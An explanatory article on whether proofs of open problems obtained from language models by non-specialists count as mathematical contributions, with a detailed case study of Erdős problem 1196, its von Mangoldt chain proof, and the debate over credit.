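# Whether mathematics produced by a language model counts as a genuine contribution when a non-specialist steers it

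## How a model's answer becomes a mathematical result

Since late 2025, people with no training in mathematical research have obtained proofs of unsolved problems by giving the problems to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text in reply to a written prompt. Typically, a hobbyist picks a problem from a public list, prompts a model several times, and passes the most promising answer to someone able to judge it. Some mathematicians regard a correct proof of an open problem as a contribution to mathematics wherever it came from, while others want a human to understand it first. The hobbyist's contribution is also disputed, and can range from almost nothing to a good deal.

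### Proofs and candidate proofs

A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as probably true but could not prove. A proof is a chain of reasoning, without gaps, from definitions and known results to the statement. A conjecture with a proof becomes a theorem. Mathematicians usually announce a new proof in a preprint, a paper posted online before any journal has examined it. A journal then sends the paper to referees, specialists who check the argument and judge how much the result matters and how it relates to earlier work.

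Before all this, a language model produces a candidate proof, a text offered as a proof that nobody has yet shown to be correct. The distinction matters because models write fluently whether or not the argument holds. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a test that put ten questions from their own unpublished work to AI systems, and many claimed solutions appeared within days. In Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, said that a model will come up with a solution 90 percent of the time and "sound confident about it". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked over many of the circulating texts and found most of them bogus. Models have become far more reliable since then, but a reader who cannot follow the argument still cannot judge from a text's tone whether it is correct.

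A person can check that a proof is correct by reading it or by using a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Rewriting a statement and its proof in such a language is called formalisation. Asterisk's *Automating Math* explains that a proof assistant on its own only checks a proof that somebody else supplies.

### Generation, verification and digestion

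Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, divided problem solving into three stages in his keynote *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, given at Stanford's *Future of Mathematics Symposium* on 2 May 2026. Proof generation is finding a complete proof, and proof verification is making sure that it has no errors. Proof digestion is understanding its main ideas, how it connects to past literature, how someone might have thought of it, and what further questions it can answer.

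A simple example shows the difference between generation, verification and digestion. The running totals of the odd numbers, starting from 1, are 1, 4, 9 and 16, which are all squares. To prove that this always happens, suppose that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 equals (n + 1)², so the pattern continues. Writing that argument down is generation. Verification means checking that the pattern holds at the start (1 = 1²), that the next odd number is 2n + 1, and that the algebra is right. A reader can do all of this without understanding why the totals are squares. Digestion means finding the reason, which is that when n² dots are arranged in a square, adding a border along two adjacent sides takes exactly 2n + 1 dots and makes the next square. This picture naturally raises the same question about cubes, where the successive layers contain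 1, 7, 19 and 37 blocks, and a second theorem follows with little extra work.

Tao said that until about a year before the talk, all three stages were hard, and people who spent months finding a proof had usually done much of the verifying and digesting along the way. Models have since made generation and verification much faster, but digestion "has not budged". Tao calls a proof that passes every check but that nobody can explain "two-thirds of a proof", and proposed testing whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions.

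The keynote's example was a proof of problem 1196 that a hobbyist, Liam Price, obtained from ChatGPT. One of its key lemmas, or intermediate results, is exactly Mertens's theorem, a standard fact about prime numbers. A human author would simply cite the theorem. ChatGPT's proof instead included a proof of the lemma without naming it, which made a routine ingredient look like a core part of the argument.

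*Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (Simons Foundation, 2026) reports that Tao later extended the scheme at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. He added community acceptance, when other mathematicians value a result and want to use it, and then canonicalisation, when it enters the textbooks. These later stages are more contentious than the early ones. Almost everyone would agree that an incorrect proof doesn't settle a problem, but Tao's wish to "redefine what a solution is" to include digestion is a proposed reform that mathematicians can reject.

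### What models could do by December 2026

Models' abilities changed abruptly. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that an unreleased model had refuted the unit distance conjecture, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, wrote that the paper would have merited acceptance by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Ten further results followed on 1 August. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that an argument began at once over how to divide the credit between people and machines.

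OpenAI's announcements came from a company with its own unreleased systems. An observation Tao (2026) made in October, in *Math 2.0*, is more relevant to a person at home. He wrote that many open problems can now be solved quickly, and that increasingly often the person typing the prompt needs no special expertise. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems and invites visitors to set an AI agent to work on any of them by pasting in a single line.

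Tao added, however, that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive computation. In a controlled test reported in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 of the hardest and most interesting open problems that Erdős posed or popularised, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. These scores may substantially understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model had to write its proof in Lean and could find a correct argument but fail to formalise it. Epoch AI (2026) reported that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by late October.

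### The Erdős problems site

Most of the documented cases involving hobbyists come from erdosproblems.com, a website listing problems posed by Erdős, who died in 1996. He spent decades travelling between colleagues' houses and handing out problems, some with cash prizes. Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them for personal use in early 2023 and put the list online. On 17 October 2026 the site's database held 1,221 problems, of which Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counted 576 as resolved and 645 as open.

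Bloom warns visitors that a problem listed as "open" may already have been solved, and tells them to search the literature before investing much effort. The problems also vary greatly in importance. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of those AI has solved were obscure, had been forgotten until the website popularised them, and were solved with small changes to well-known techniques. The unit distance conjecture was a clear exception.

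Several things drew hobbyists to the site. Its problems are mostly in number theory, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other fields, and some are easy enough that a weak model might solve them. In August 2025 Bloom added a comment section, where strangers began to work together regardless of position. That autumn Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company, posted an argument there, defended it against an objection from Tao, and convinced him. The forum's rules also welcome certain kinds of AI contribution, which Tao contrasted with the far more restrictive policy of MathOverflow, another forum for research questions. Bloom expressed surprise to Quanta Magazine that, before the unit distance result, most of the new solutions had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models,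 despite the attention of large companies.

Welcoming AI contributions also left more work for people to check. A wiki page that tracks AI contributions to the problems used to list one or two claimed solutions at a time as awaiting assessment. After the release of GPT-5.5 and the publicity around problem 1196, Tao reported a backlog of nearly twenty. Bloom complained about papers of 100 to 200 pages that models had written and checked, and that no human had read or would read.

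### What the person does

Here, steering means directing a model, and curating means choosing which of its outputs to keep, discard, check further or publish. An autonomous run is an attempt in which the model gets no human help after the first prompt. The practice of Liam Price and his friend Kevin Barreto, as Quanta Magazine describes it, includes nearly everything a non-specialist can do.

Steering starts with the choice of problem. In December 2025 the two began giving a model called GPT-5.2 whole batches of Erdős problems, so they chose only loosely. They then worked on the wording of their prompts. They had noticed that the model made little headway if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they made the problem look easier than it was. To criticize a proposed solution, Price would open a fresh instance of the chatbot with no memory of the earlier conversation, ask it to check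 the work, and repeat this until something workable emerged. None of these steps requires the person to understand the mathematics, and companies have built software that runs the checking loop automatically. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that models used as checkers miss many errors and detect some that do not exist.

Curating begins with deciding that an answer is worth keeping. The person can then search the literature for an earlier solution. Price and Barreto learned the importance of this step after Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 early on Christmas morning, describing it as, to the best of their knowledge, the first fully autonomous solution of an Erdős problem by a language model. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. The person can also formalise the proof, or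 have software do it. When the pair found a solution to problem 728 in early January, Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from the start-up Harmonic, to certify the logic. Finally, the person has to find an expert who will read the proof. Barreto helped Price with that as well, and it may be the hardest step to automate because it depends on a busy person's goodwill.

"Non-specialist" means someone without research training in the area of the problem, and the word covers people with very different abilities:

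- Price, by his own assessment, cannot verify the solutions he obtains. Castelvecchi writes that he has no formal training in mathematics and has yet to attend university; Quanta Magazine has him studying some mathematics "in college" and leaving early. The two accounts fit together if "college" has its British sense of a school for sixteen- to eighteen-year-olds.
- Barreto is a mathematics undergraduate at the University of Cambridge.
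- Van Doorn almost completed a master's degree in mathematics at KU Leuven in Belgium, and has proved results without AI.
- Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, is the forum's most prolific participant, and had ChatGPT write up the formalised solution of problem 728.

The range matters because the same sequence of prompts can involve quite different work. Van Doorn takes an idea from a model, tries to understand it, then simplifies and generalises it, which is what Tao calls digestion. Van Doorn still said that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers, since the ideas in them were not his.

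### Two questions

Van Doorn's remark points to the difference between whether a result counts as a contribution to mathematics and whether the person who obtained it counts as a contributor, and so deserves credit. People often confuse the two when arguing about this subject. Credit here means recognition for the result, which is separate from responsibility for its correctness.

Suppose a retired nurse pastes an open problem into a chatbot, gets back a five-page argument she doesn't understand, and posts it on a forum. A specialist finds the argument correct and new, and uses its central trick to settle two more problems. Mathematics has gained a theorem and a method, but one can reasonably doubt that the nurse contributed to the mathematics, since all she did to produce the argument was pick a problem from a list and give it to the chatbot.

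In another version of the story, the nurse spends a winter learning the subject, notices that all of the model's attempts fail at the same step, and suggests the inequality that repairs it. The finished proof is correct, but a month later someone finds the same theorem, with much the same proof, in a journal from 1983. This time the nurse has done real mathematical work, but the proof adds almost nothing to mathematics.

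To judge the nurse's share in either story, an outsider would need to know how the proof came about and who or what produced each part. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the prompts and conversations behind many announced AI results remain unpublished, so human insight may have steered the search to an unknown degree.

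## A worked case: Erdős problem 1196

Liam Price publicly shared the conversation in which ChatGPT proved the conjecture in problem 1196, including his prompt, and mathematicians discussed the proof openly on the Erdős problems forum. Price and seven others then wrote a paper that states what AI did for most of its theorems. Few other cases are as well documented. Judging how much came from the model requires understanding the proof's main idea, which uses only division, logarithms and a little probability.

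### The conjecture

A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is primitive if no member divides another. The set {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {6, 10, 30} is not, since 6 divides 30. The prime numbers form a primitive set. So do the whole numbers from 51 to 100, because doubling any of them gives more than 100.

Erdős compared primitive sets by giving each member n the weight 1/(n log n), where log is the natural logarithm, and adding up the weights. The number 2 weighs about 0.72, 3 about 0.30 and 101 about 0.002. The sum over all whole numbers from 2 upwards is infinite, but in 1935 Erdős proved that a single bound holds for the sums of all primitive sets. In 1986 he asked whether the primes, whose sum is about 1.64, have the largest sum of any primitive set. This question is problem 164 on Bloom's list. Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford, proved that they do in *A proof of the Erdős primitive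 set conjecture* (2022), as part of his doctoral thesis.

Problem 1196 is about primitive sets that contain only large numbers. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured in 1966 that if every member of a primitive set A is at least x, then

Σ 1/(n log n) ≤ 1 + o(1), adding over all n in A.

The o(1) term allows a primitive set of numbers above x to have a sum slightly greater than 1, but the possible excess shrinks to zero as x grows. No smaller number can replace the 1, because the set of all products of exactly k primes has a sum that approaches 1 as k increases.

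The best bound before April 2026 was due to Lichtman, who showed that the sum is at most about 1.399 for sets of large numbers. This bound is exactly e^γ × π/4, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, and e^γ is the interesting factor.

### How the proof works

In a divisibility chain, each number divides the next, as in 2, 6, 12, 60. A primitive set contains at most one number from any such chain, because the smaller of any two numbers in the chain divides the larger.

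If the chain is chosen at random, each number n has some probability h(n) of being in it. Adding h(n) over the members of a primitive set A gives the average number of those members in the chain. That average is at most 1, since no chain contains more than one member of A. So the conjecture follows if someone can build a random chain that contains each large n with probability about 1/(n log n).

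Combinatorialists had long used this argument on subsets of a finite set. The LYM inequality, named after Lubell, Yamamoto and Meshalkin, limits how many subsets one can pick if none may contain another, and a short proof removes elements one at a time in random order. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Tao (2026) writes that nobody working on primitive sets had explicitly used such random chains, although they look very natural in hindsight.

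Everything depends on which random chain one picks. The one in ChatGPT's proof, as Tao formulates it, uses the von Mangoldt function, which number theorists write as Λ(q). It equals log p if q is a prime p or a power of p, and 0 otherwise. So Λ(2), Λ(4) and Λ(8) all equal log 2, Λ(3) equals log 3, and Λ(6) is 0. For any n, adding Λ(q) over all the divisors q of n gives exactly log n:

Σ Λ(q) = log n, adding over all q that divide n.

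This identity expresses the fact that a whole number splits into primes in only one way. Dividing both sides by log n gives terms Λ(q)/log n that add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The chain moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, then repeats the process from each new number until it reaches 1.

Take n = 12, whose logarithm is about 2.485. The divisors 2 and 4 each have Λ = log 2 ≈ 0.693, the divisor 3 has Λ = log 3 ≈ 1.099, and 1, 6 and 12 have Λ = 0. Dividing by 2.485 gives the first step:

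- to 12/2 = 6 with probability about 0.279
- to 12/4 = 3 with probability about 0.279
- to 12/3 = 4 with probability about 0.442

From 6 the chain goes to 3 with probability 0.387 or to 2 with probability 0.613. From 4 it goes to 2 or 1 with probability 0.5 each. We can check the rule about primitive sets on {2, 3}. Starting from 12, the chain passes through 2 with probability 0.392 and through 3 with probability 0.387, for a total of 0.779. With the remaining probability of 0.221, it goes from 12 to 4 to 1 without visiting either prime.

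A chain that starts from a single number would miss most members of A, so the proof starts chains from many numbers between x and a very large upper limit. It gives each starting number a probability mass, chosen so that the total mass passing through every n in that range equals 1/(n log n). This is possible because the mass arriving at n from its multiples never exceeds 1/(n log n), so the starting mass never has to be negative. Each chain contains at most one member of A, so the sum of 1/(n log n) over A is at most the total mass.

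The last step is to measure that total, which is easiest where the chains drop below x. By Mertens's theorem, the mass that lands on each n below x is at most about 1/(n log x). The sum of 1/n over all n below x is about log x, so the total is at most about 1. The argument also shows that the excess over 1 is at most a constant times 1/log x, which is stronger than the conjectured bound.

### Where the earlier work lost a factor

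Earlier papers had also relied on a chain, without describing it as one. Each step divides by the largest prime factor, so 12 always goes to 4, then 2, then 1. The chain is deterministic going down, but one can also run it upwards from 1 as a random process, multiplying by primes that never get smaller, and ask how often it passes through a given n.

The upward chain is biased towards numbers whose largest prime factor is small for their size. If n has a prime factor nearly as large as n, the chain passes through n with only about 0.56 of the desired probability 1/(n log n). Covering these numbers too means weakening the final bound by a factor of 1/0.56, which is e^γ, or about 1.78. Erdős's 1935 argument already contained this weaker bound implicitly.

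Lichtman lowered the bound from 1.78 to 1.399 by also tracking the second-largest prime factor. In the comments under Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196*, he wrote that he had long hoped to extend this to the k largest primes, but that led to an optimisation problem over a k-dimensional integral, which looked very complicated. The von Mangoldt chain avoids this problem. It can remove any prime factor of n but is more likely to remove large ones, which eliminates the bias towards numbers with small prime factors and, with it, the e^γ.

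Tao told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". On the forum, he first described the wrong turn as moving the problem to a continuous setting, but another participant objected that neither Erdős's argument nor Lichtman's later one was continuous. Tao then revised his description, saying that the older methods tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new one uses all the prime factors. This second description fits the mathematics better than the simpler versions in the press.

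### The prompt and the 80 minutes

Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* gives the fullest account of how the proof came about. On Monday 13 April 2026 Price, who was 23 and had no advanced mathematics training, was "just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes". He did not know what problem 1196 was about, or that Lichtman and others had tried to solve it and got stuck. An AI researcher had given him and Barreto a ChatGPT Pro subscription each after their earlier work on the Erdős problems. The subscription gave Price access to the model he used, GPT-5.4 Pro, which was not available to free users.

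The text of his prompt appears on the discussion site Hacker News, in the thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, which pr337h4m opened. A reader copied it there from Price's shared conversation, with a placeholder where the statement of the problem stood. The prompt contained the following, in this order:

- an instruction not to search the internet
- an explanation that this was a test of how well the model could craft "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs" for a problem about "number theory and primitive sets"
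- a request for "a full unconditional proof or disproof", meaning one that does not rest on any unproved hypothesis
- the problem itself
- a reminder that the argument "may require non-trivial, creative and novel elements"

Apart from the problem and the name of its subject, none of this is mathematics. Price suggested no method and no intermediate result, and did not tell the model which answer to expect. He also left out that the problem was open, in keeping with the habit he and Barreto had of making problems look easier than they were. Even so, Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) goes slightly too far in reporting that he fed in the problem statement without other information, since most of the wording was encouragement. (The magazine also has him living in the United States; Castelvecchi places him in southwest England.)

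The model returned a proof after 80 minutes and 17 seconds. It then took about 30 minutes to turn the proof into a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Price's only part in finding the argument was the first message. On the forum, he contrasted this with problem 851, which took more than twenty further prompts and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of the model's time.

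### From Price to the experts

Price thought the answer "looked like a right solution" but could not judge it further. He sent it to Barreto, who saw that it was special and alerted experts. They soon took an interest.

Barreto was a second-year undergraduate, but he was well prepared. Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, had profiled him some weeks before problem 1196 was solved. By seventeen he was reading new research in analytic number theory, the problem's field. In late 2025 he had solved one Erdős problem in number theory without AI and made partial progress on another. So the first person to recognise the value of the proof knew the area, even though he had no research degree. The Decoder reports that he also told the forum he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team, which gave him a reason to be pleased with the result. But Tao and Lichtman came to the same view after reading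 the proof, so we don't have to rely much on his judgement alone.

Neither Lichtman nor Tao thought the proof was well written. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output "was actually quite poor" and that an expert had to sift through it to work out what it meant. Tao remarked on the forum that AI-generated proofs, including this one, tend to dwell on routine steps and pass quickly over the original ones, and its unlabelled proof of Mertens's theorem is an example. He and Lichtman produced a shorter version that made the main idea clear. Lichtman's complaint was about the exposition, and the later paper credits the initial proof to the model's run alone. But a proof that only a specialist could decipher would have been little use to Price on his own, or to most readers of the forum.

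Meanwhile, Barreto used software from the start-up Math Inc. to translate the proof into Lean, which confirmed it. Bloom's page now lists the problem as proved and verified in Lean, and records that it "was solved by GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)".

### Looking for the source of the idea

Tao read the summary of the model's reasoning in the shared conversation to find out where the von Mangoldt chain had come from. The model first proposed controlling a primitive set with a random chain, as in the LYM inequality. Halfway through, it dropped that plan, tried other directions and began looking for counterexamples. It then returned to random chains, but with weights closer to those of the older method. The von Mangoldt function does not appear in the summary. Tao called the process chaotic and added that a human mathematician's early attempts would probably look similar.

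Another participant asked the model to audit its own reasoning. Tao found the audit somewhat helpful but inconclusive at the critical points. He wanted to know when the key idea first emerged and why the model kept it after discarding so many others. Neither answer is on record, even though this is one of the best-documented cases. A summary of this kind leaves out most of what the model generated, so the missing answers are not evidence that the idea came from somewhere else.

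Tao at first suggested that the model might just have been lucky, because several similar chains that remove one prime at a time have formulas too irregular to settle the problem directly. A participant replied that luck was not quite the right word. The von Mangoldt chain works because its defining equation does not depend on how n factors, so its solution need not either. The same participant still suspected that the model had needed some luck to find the chain, given how AI performed on similar problems at the time.

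Tao also raised the possibility of survivor bias. People were running thousands of instances of these models on Erdős problems and reporting almost only the successes, so a single impressive proof might be a chance success among many unreported failures. He proposed running the same model on problem 1196 again, without internet access, and publishing the failures along with the successes.

The consultancy Arb Research sent Tao ten such runs of GPT-5.4 Pro, in which the model was told not to search the internet. From a quick reading, he reported that eight claimed a proof and the other two rated the conjecture plausible. The eight took between 38 and 67 minutes. Nearly all ten runs tried to use a random chain with a good chance of hitting each number, although none highlighted the von Mangoldt chain. Several reached a sharper statement than Price's run had, replacing 1/(n log n) with a weight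 that is almost equal to it for large n and whose sum over any primitive set is at most 1.

Eight claims that Tao read quickly are weaker evidence than eight checked proofs, but they make a lucky accident unlikely. Tao changed his explanation accordingly. He now thought the problem had several natural approaches that made it quite tractable, and that the literature had settled on a less suitable one. So another person with the same subscription could probably have obtained a proof that April by choosing the same problem. After the story came out, readers of the Hacker News thread tried Price's prompt. One got a proof of the sharper bound from the newer GPT-5.5 Pro in 17 minutes, though nobody in the thread checked it. Another, on the free plan, did not come close to a proof.

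### The paper of May 2026

On 4 May, three weeks after Price's prompt, Tao announced a paper that developed the method. Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao wrote it with Boris Alexeev, Yanyang Li, Jibran Iqbal Shah and Quanyu Tang, and the eight names appear in alphabetical order. Alexeev lists OpenAI as his affiliation, six of the others list a university, and Price lists none.

The paper has six main theorems. Three of them, besides problem 1196, settled questions that had been open, and two give new proofs of known results. Its disclosure describes the part AI played as follows:

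- Problem 1196: an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro generated the initial proof.
- Problem 1217, another conjecture of Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi from 1966: a similar run produced the initial proof.
- Problem 164, which Lichtman had already solved: GPT-5.4 Pro assisted with a new and shorter proof. The main human contributions were the chain itself and the suggestion of two inequalities that make it work.
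- A revised form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, about primitive sets of odd numbers with at least k prime factors: an early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted with the initial proof. The theorem says that such a set has at most the sum of all products of exactly k of the primes involved.
- The claim that 2 is "Erdős-strong", meaning that no primitive set of even numbers has a larger sum than the set {2} on its own, about 0.72: GPT-5.4 Pro helped to prove it.
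- An inequality of Ahlswede, Khachatrian and Sárközy, which limits how much of a primitive set can lie in a given range: the disclosure mentions no AI help with the new proof.

The authors also used ChatGPT to write code for figures, search the literature, proofread and run numerical checks. They developed five of the paper's remarks from ChatGPT's suggestions and discarded several others.

In Problem 164, people and a model worked on the same proof. The von Mangoldt chain does not quite suit this problem, because it can jump from a prime power straight to 1, as it did above from 4. In the modified chain, a power of a prime always passes through the prime itself, so 4 can only go to 2. A chain that starts at 12 now always ends at either 2, with probability 0.613, or 3, with probability 0.387. When the chain runs upwards from the primes, with a starting mass of 1/(p log p) on each prime p,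 it passes through every larger number n with total mass 1/(n log n). A primitive set meets each upward chain at most once, so its sum is at most the sum over the primes. Lichtman had already proved this in 2022 by a longer argument.

Problem 1217 is the reverse question, about finding a long divisibility chain inside a given set. Suppose the weights 1/(n log n) of the set's members up to x sum to at least a fixed fraction of log log x, for arbitrarily large x. The conjecture was that the set then contains a correspondingly dense infinite divisibility chain. The random chain that solved problem 1196 gives most of the answer. The average number of the set's members it contains up to x is about the sum of their weights, and some chain must contain at least the average number. This works for only one value of x at a time. Getting a single infinite chain that contains enough members at infinitely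 many values of x also requires showing that the count does not vary too much. The proof of this uses a bound on the average of the count's square.

According to the disclosure, the final proofs were "generated and reviewed by the human authors", who used the AI-generated proofs as starting points where appropriate. This is consistent with the autonomous runs, because the model found the first proof of problem 1196 and people wrote the one printed in the paper. The disclosure is the authors' own account, and it is more precise about the models than about the people, since it does not specify which of the eight authors did what. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* identifies the query that solved problem 1196 as Price's, but an outsider cannot tell what else, if anything, he did for the paper.

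Others soon extended the method. Nat Sothanaphan, using GPT, sharpened the bound in problem 1196 to 1 + γ/log x plus a smaller error. Przemek Chojecki used similar chains, again with GPT-5.4, to answer problem 858, about sets that satisfy a weaker condition than being primitive. The comments on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #858* record that this took back-and-forth with several instances of the model, because a single prompt was not enough. Will Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky found versions for polynomials and permutations. But the paper describes an unsuccessful search for a suitable chain for problem 143, which asks about sets of real numbers that are only approximately primitive.

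The paper also drew on the ten runs from Arb Research. In two of them, the model built its chains from random clocks attached to the prime factors. Tao developed this into the zeta process, a random number that gains or loses prime factors as a parameter changes, and described it as a first step towards a "developmental anatomy of integers". The construction was implicit in the model's output, but people named it, connected it to earlier probability theory and suggested that it might be worth building a theory around, with some help from other AI systems in searching the literature.

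The model found a proof in under an hour and a half. Eight people, with help from models, then spent up to three weeks explaining the proof and exploring what else it could be used for. Tao still called the paper a work in progress when he announced it. The table shows who or what did each part of the work.

| Stage | Who or what did it | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Posing the problem | Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi | Stating the conjecture in 1966 |
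| Choosing the problem and writing the prompt | Price | The problem statement, a ban on internet search and encouragement, with no mathematical idea |
| Finding the first proof | GPT-5.4 Pro | An autonomous run of 80 minutes |
| First write-up | GPT-5.4 Pro | About 30 more minutes |
| Keeping the answer and passing it on | Price | Noticing that it looked right, and sending it to Barreto |
| Recognising its interest | Barreto | Judging that the proof was special, and alerting experts |
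| Making it readable | Lichtman and Tao | Working out the main idea and shortening the argument |
| Formal check | Barreto, with Math Inc.'s software | Translating the proof into Lean |
| Repeating the experiment | Arb Research, with GPT-5.4 Pro | Ten further runs, of which eight claimed a proof |
| Extending the method | The eight authors and others on the forum, with GPT-5.4 Pro and an early GPT-5.5 Pro | Settling three more open questions and reproving two known results |
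| Writing the final proofs | The eight authors | Reworking and reviewing the arguments, some of which began as AI output |

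## The view that a correct new theorem counts whoever obtained it

Many mathematicians hold that a correct new theorem is a contribution to mathematics, whether a professor, a hobbyist or a machine obtained it. On this view, the proof for problem 1196 counts even though Liam Price's prompt contained no mathematics and he could not check the answer.

The main reason is that readers can check a proof for themselves. A biologist who reports an experiment asks readers to trust that it went as described, so the biologist's training and reputation matter. A published proof contains all the evidence for its theorem, so if every step follows, the theorem is true whoever wrote the proof.

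Mathematicians who already use AI for small parts of their work have a further reason to agree. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no good reason to let a machine prove a lemma but forbid it to prove the main theorem. Idrissi, who teaches at Université Paris Cité, asks two or three other models to find fault with a promising argument and then reads it critically. This supports accepting machine proofs from someone able to check them, but it doesn't settle whether to accept them from someone who can't.

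The way mathematicians reward work also supports the view. Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, argues that they have always valued the first proof of a new theorem above a nicer proof of an old one. Mathematicians are applauded for explaining a proof well, but they can get a job for being the first to complete one, and hardly anyone applies for a grant to make a known proof easier to digest. Zibrowius suggests that these priorities may have been wrong. Still, mathematicians who have rewarded new theorems in this way will find it awkward to say that they count for nothing when a chatbot supplies them.

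### A theorem as a public good

A theorem is a public good in the economist's sense, because any number of people can use it without using it up and nobody can easily keep others from using it. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, argues from the public benefit of new theorems in *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay published on Proofs and Prompts, a site where mathematicians discuss AI. He is replying to colleagues who want to keep AI away from certain problems, or out of mathematics altogether, because they think the point of research is the slow growth of human understanding.

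Juhász imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks by using AI, but decline because they think what really matters is running the experiments themselves. Nobody would accept that. So either solving mathematical problems has no value for the public, in which case the public might ask why it pays for this work, or keeping AI away from the problems works against the public good. Juhász thinks the problems do matter, and points out that researchers have applied several branches of mathematics to detecting and treating cancer. Juhász also compares defenders of human-only research to a coachman who insists, when the first cars appear, that the purpose of travel was always to enjoy the scenery.

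The cancer comparison works better for some theorems than for others. A drug can cure a patient who doesn't know how it works, and a few theorems are useful to people who don't understand their proofs. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) describes a striking recent case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof came with about seventeen million lines of Lean code, and a day later two organisations that support Lean and its library certified that it proved the standard statement. Number theorists had published many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and they could now drop the "if" from all of them without understanding the new proof. Alpöge is a research mathematician,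 but they could have done the same if someone with no mathematical training had released the files.

Problem 1196 has been useful in a different way. The results that followed it came mostly from the von Mangoldt chain, which people could extend once they had worked out what the model had done. Juhász allows for this, and the argument is about proofs that people can read and check, since a bare yes or no would give nobody a technique to study or generalise. Others can therefore benefit immediately when they need only a theorem's statement, but it takes longer when they need the method.

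Even some sceptics accept part of the argument. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, writes in *Care for a little more AI?* (2026) that it would be absurd to deny the benefit for problems with direct and urgent applications, but he questions whether the rest of mathematics needs a rapid proliferation of AI-generated proofs. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that anyone who cares about the applications of mathematics cannot refuse discoveries made with AI. Neither point does much to support the typical hobbyist's result, such as a bound on primitive sets, which has no immediate practical use. For such results, the public-good argument must rest on the value of knowledge for its own sake or on the chance of unforeseen uses. Juhász mentions both, and adds that if mathematics is closer to art, people can still value human proofs alongside machine proofs, as they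 value handmade goods.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of problems, and the reactions give some idea of how far working mathematicians accept the view. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses over the next few days. Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable" and wrote that one of them had seemed like complete science fiction. Nicholas Williams wrote that mathematicians had certainly learnt many new facts, though the end goal must always be human understanding.

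Roman Sauer's response is the most informative because it concerns his own work. His favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from another field, ergodic theory. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. Both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as possible. If the solutions are correct, a specialist has learnt that his own method applies more widely than he knew, and it's hard to see why that should count for less because the discovery came from a machine.

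Henry Wilton was far more hostile. He wrote that open problems are a resource mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that they give the subject structure and long-term goals. He accused OpenAI of washing those structures away for financial gain. But his complaint depends on the solutions counting, since a worthless solution would leave the problem open. He objects to what the company did to the community, which can be a serious harm even if every theorem is correct. All of these reactions were first impressions, written before anyone could have checked most of the proofs, and they concern a company's release rather than a hobbyist's.

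### Two identical papers

Hadari and Koberda's thought experiment, which isolates what the origin of a proof can change, began with a real paper. In late September 2026, a journal asked one of them for a brief opinion on a submission by a prominent author, and as he read it he began to suspect that AI had generated all of it. The paper disclosed that AI had helped, so he didn't feel deceived. He didn't object to AI in research, and his unease didn't come from doubts about correctness. Still, he felt the paper should meet a different standard from one a person had written without AI a year earlier.

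To find out why, Hadari and Koberda imagine two papers that are identical word for word. People wrote one without any AI, which they call an "AI-vegan" paper, and a machine generated the other. Anyone who learns something from one could learn it from the other, so if their origin matters, it must be because of something outside the text.

Hadari and Koberda find two such things. One is the presumption that somebody has engaged with the mathematics. Readers used to assume that a paper's author had thought hard about the subject and judged it worth attention, but they no longer can. This presumption was never very reliable. A person might understand a subject deeply and convey only part of it, or publish a mechanical calculation without thinking much about what it means. Another might study an AI-generated result until they understand it thoroughly.

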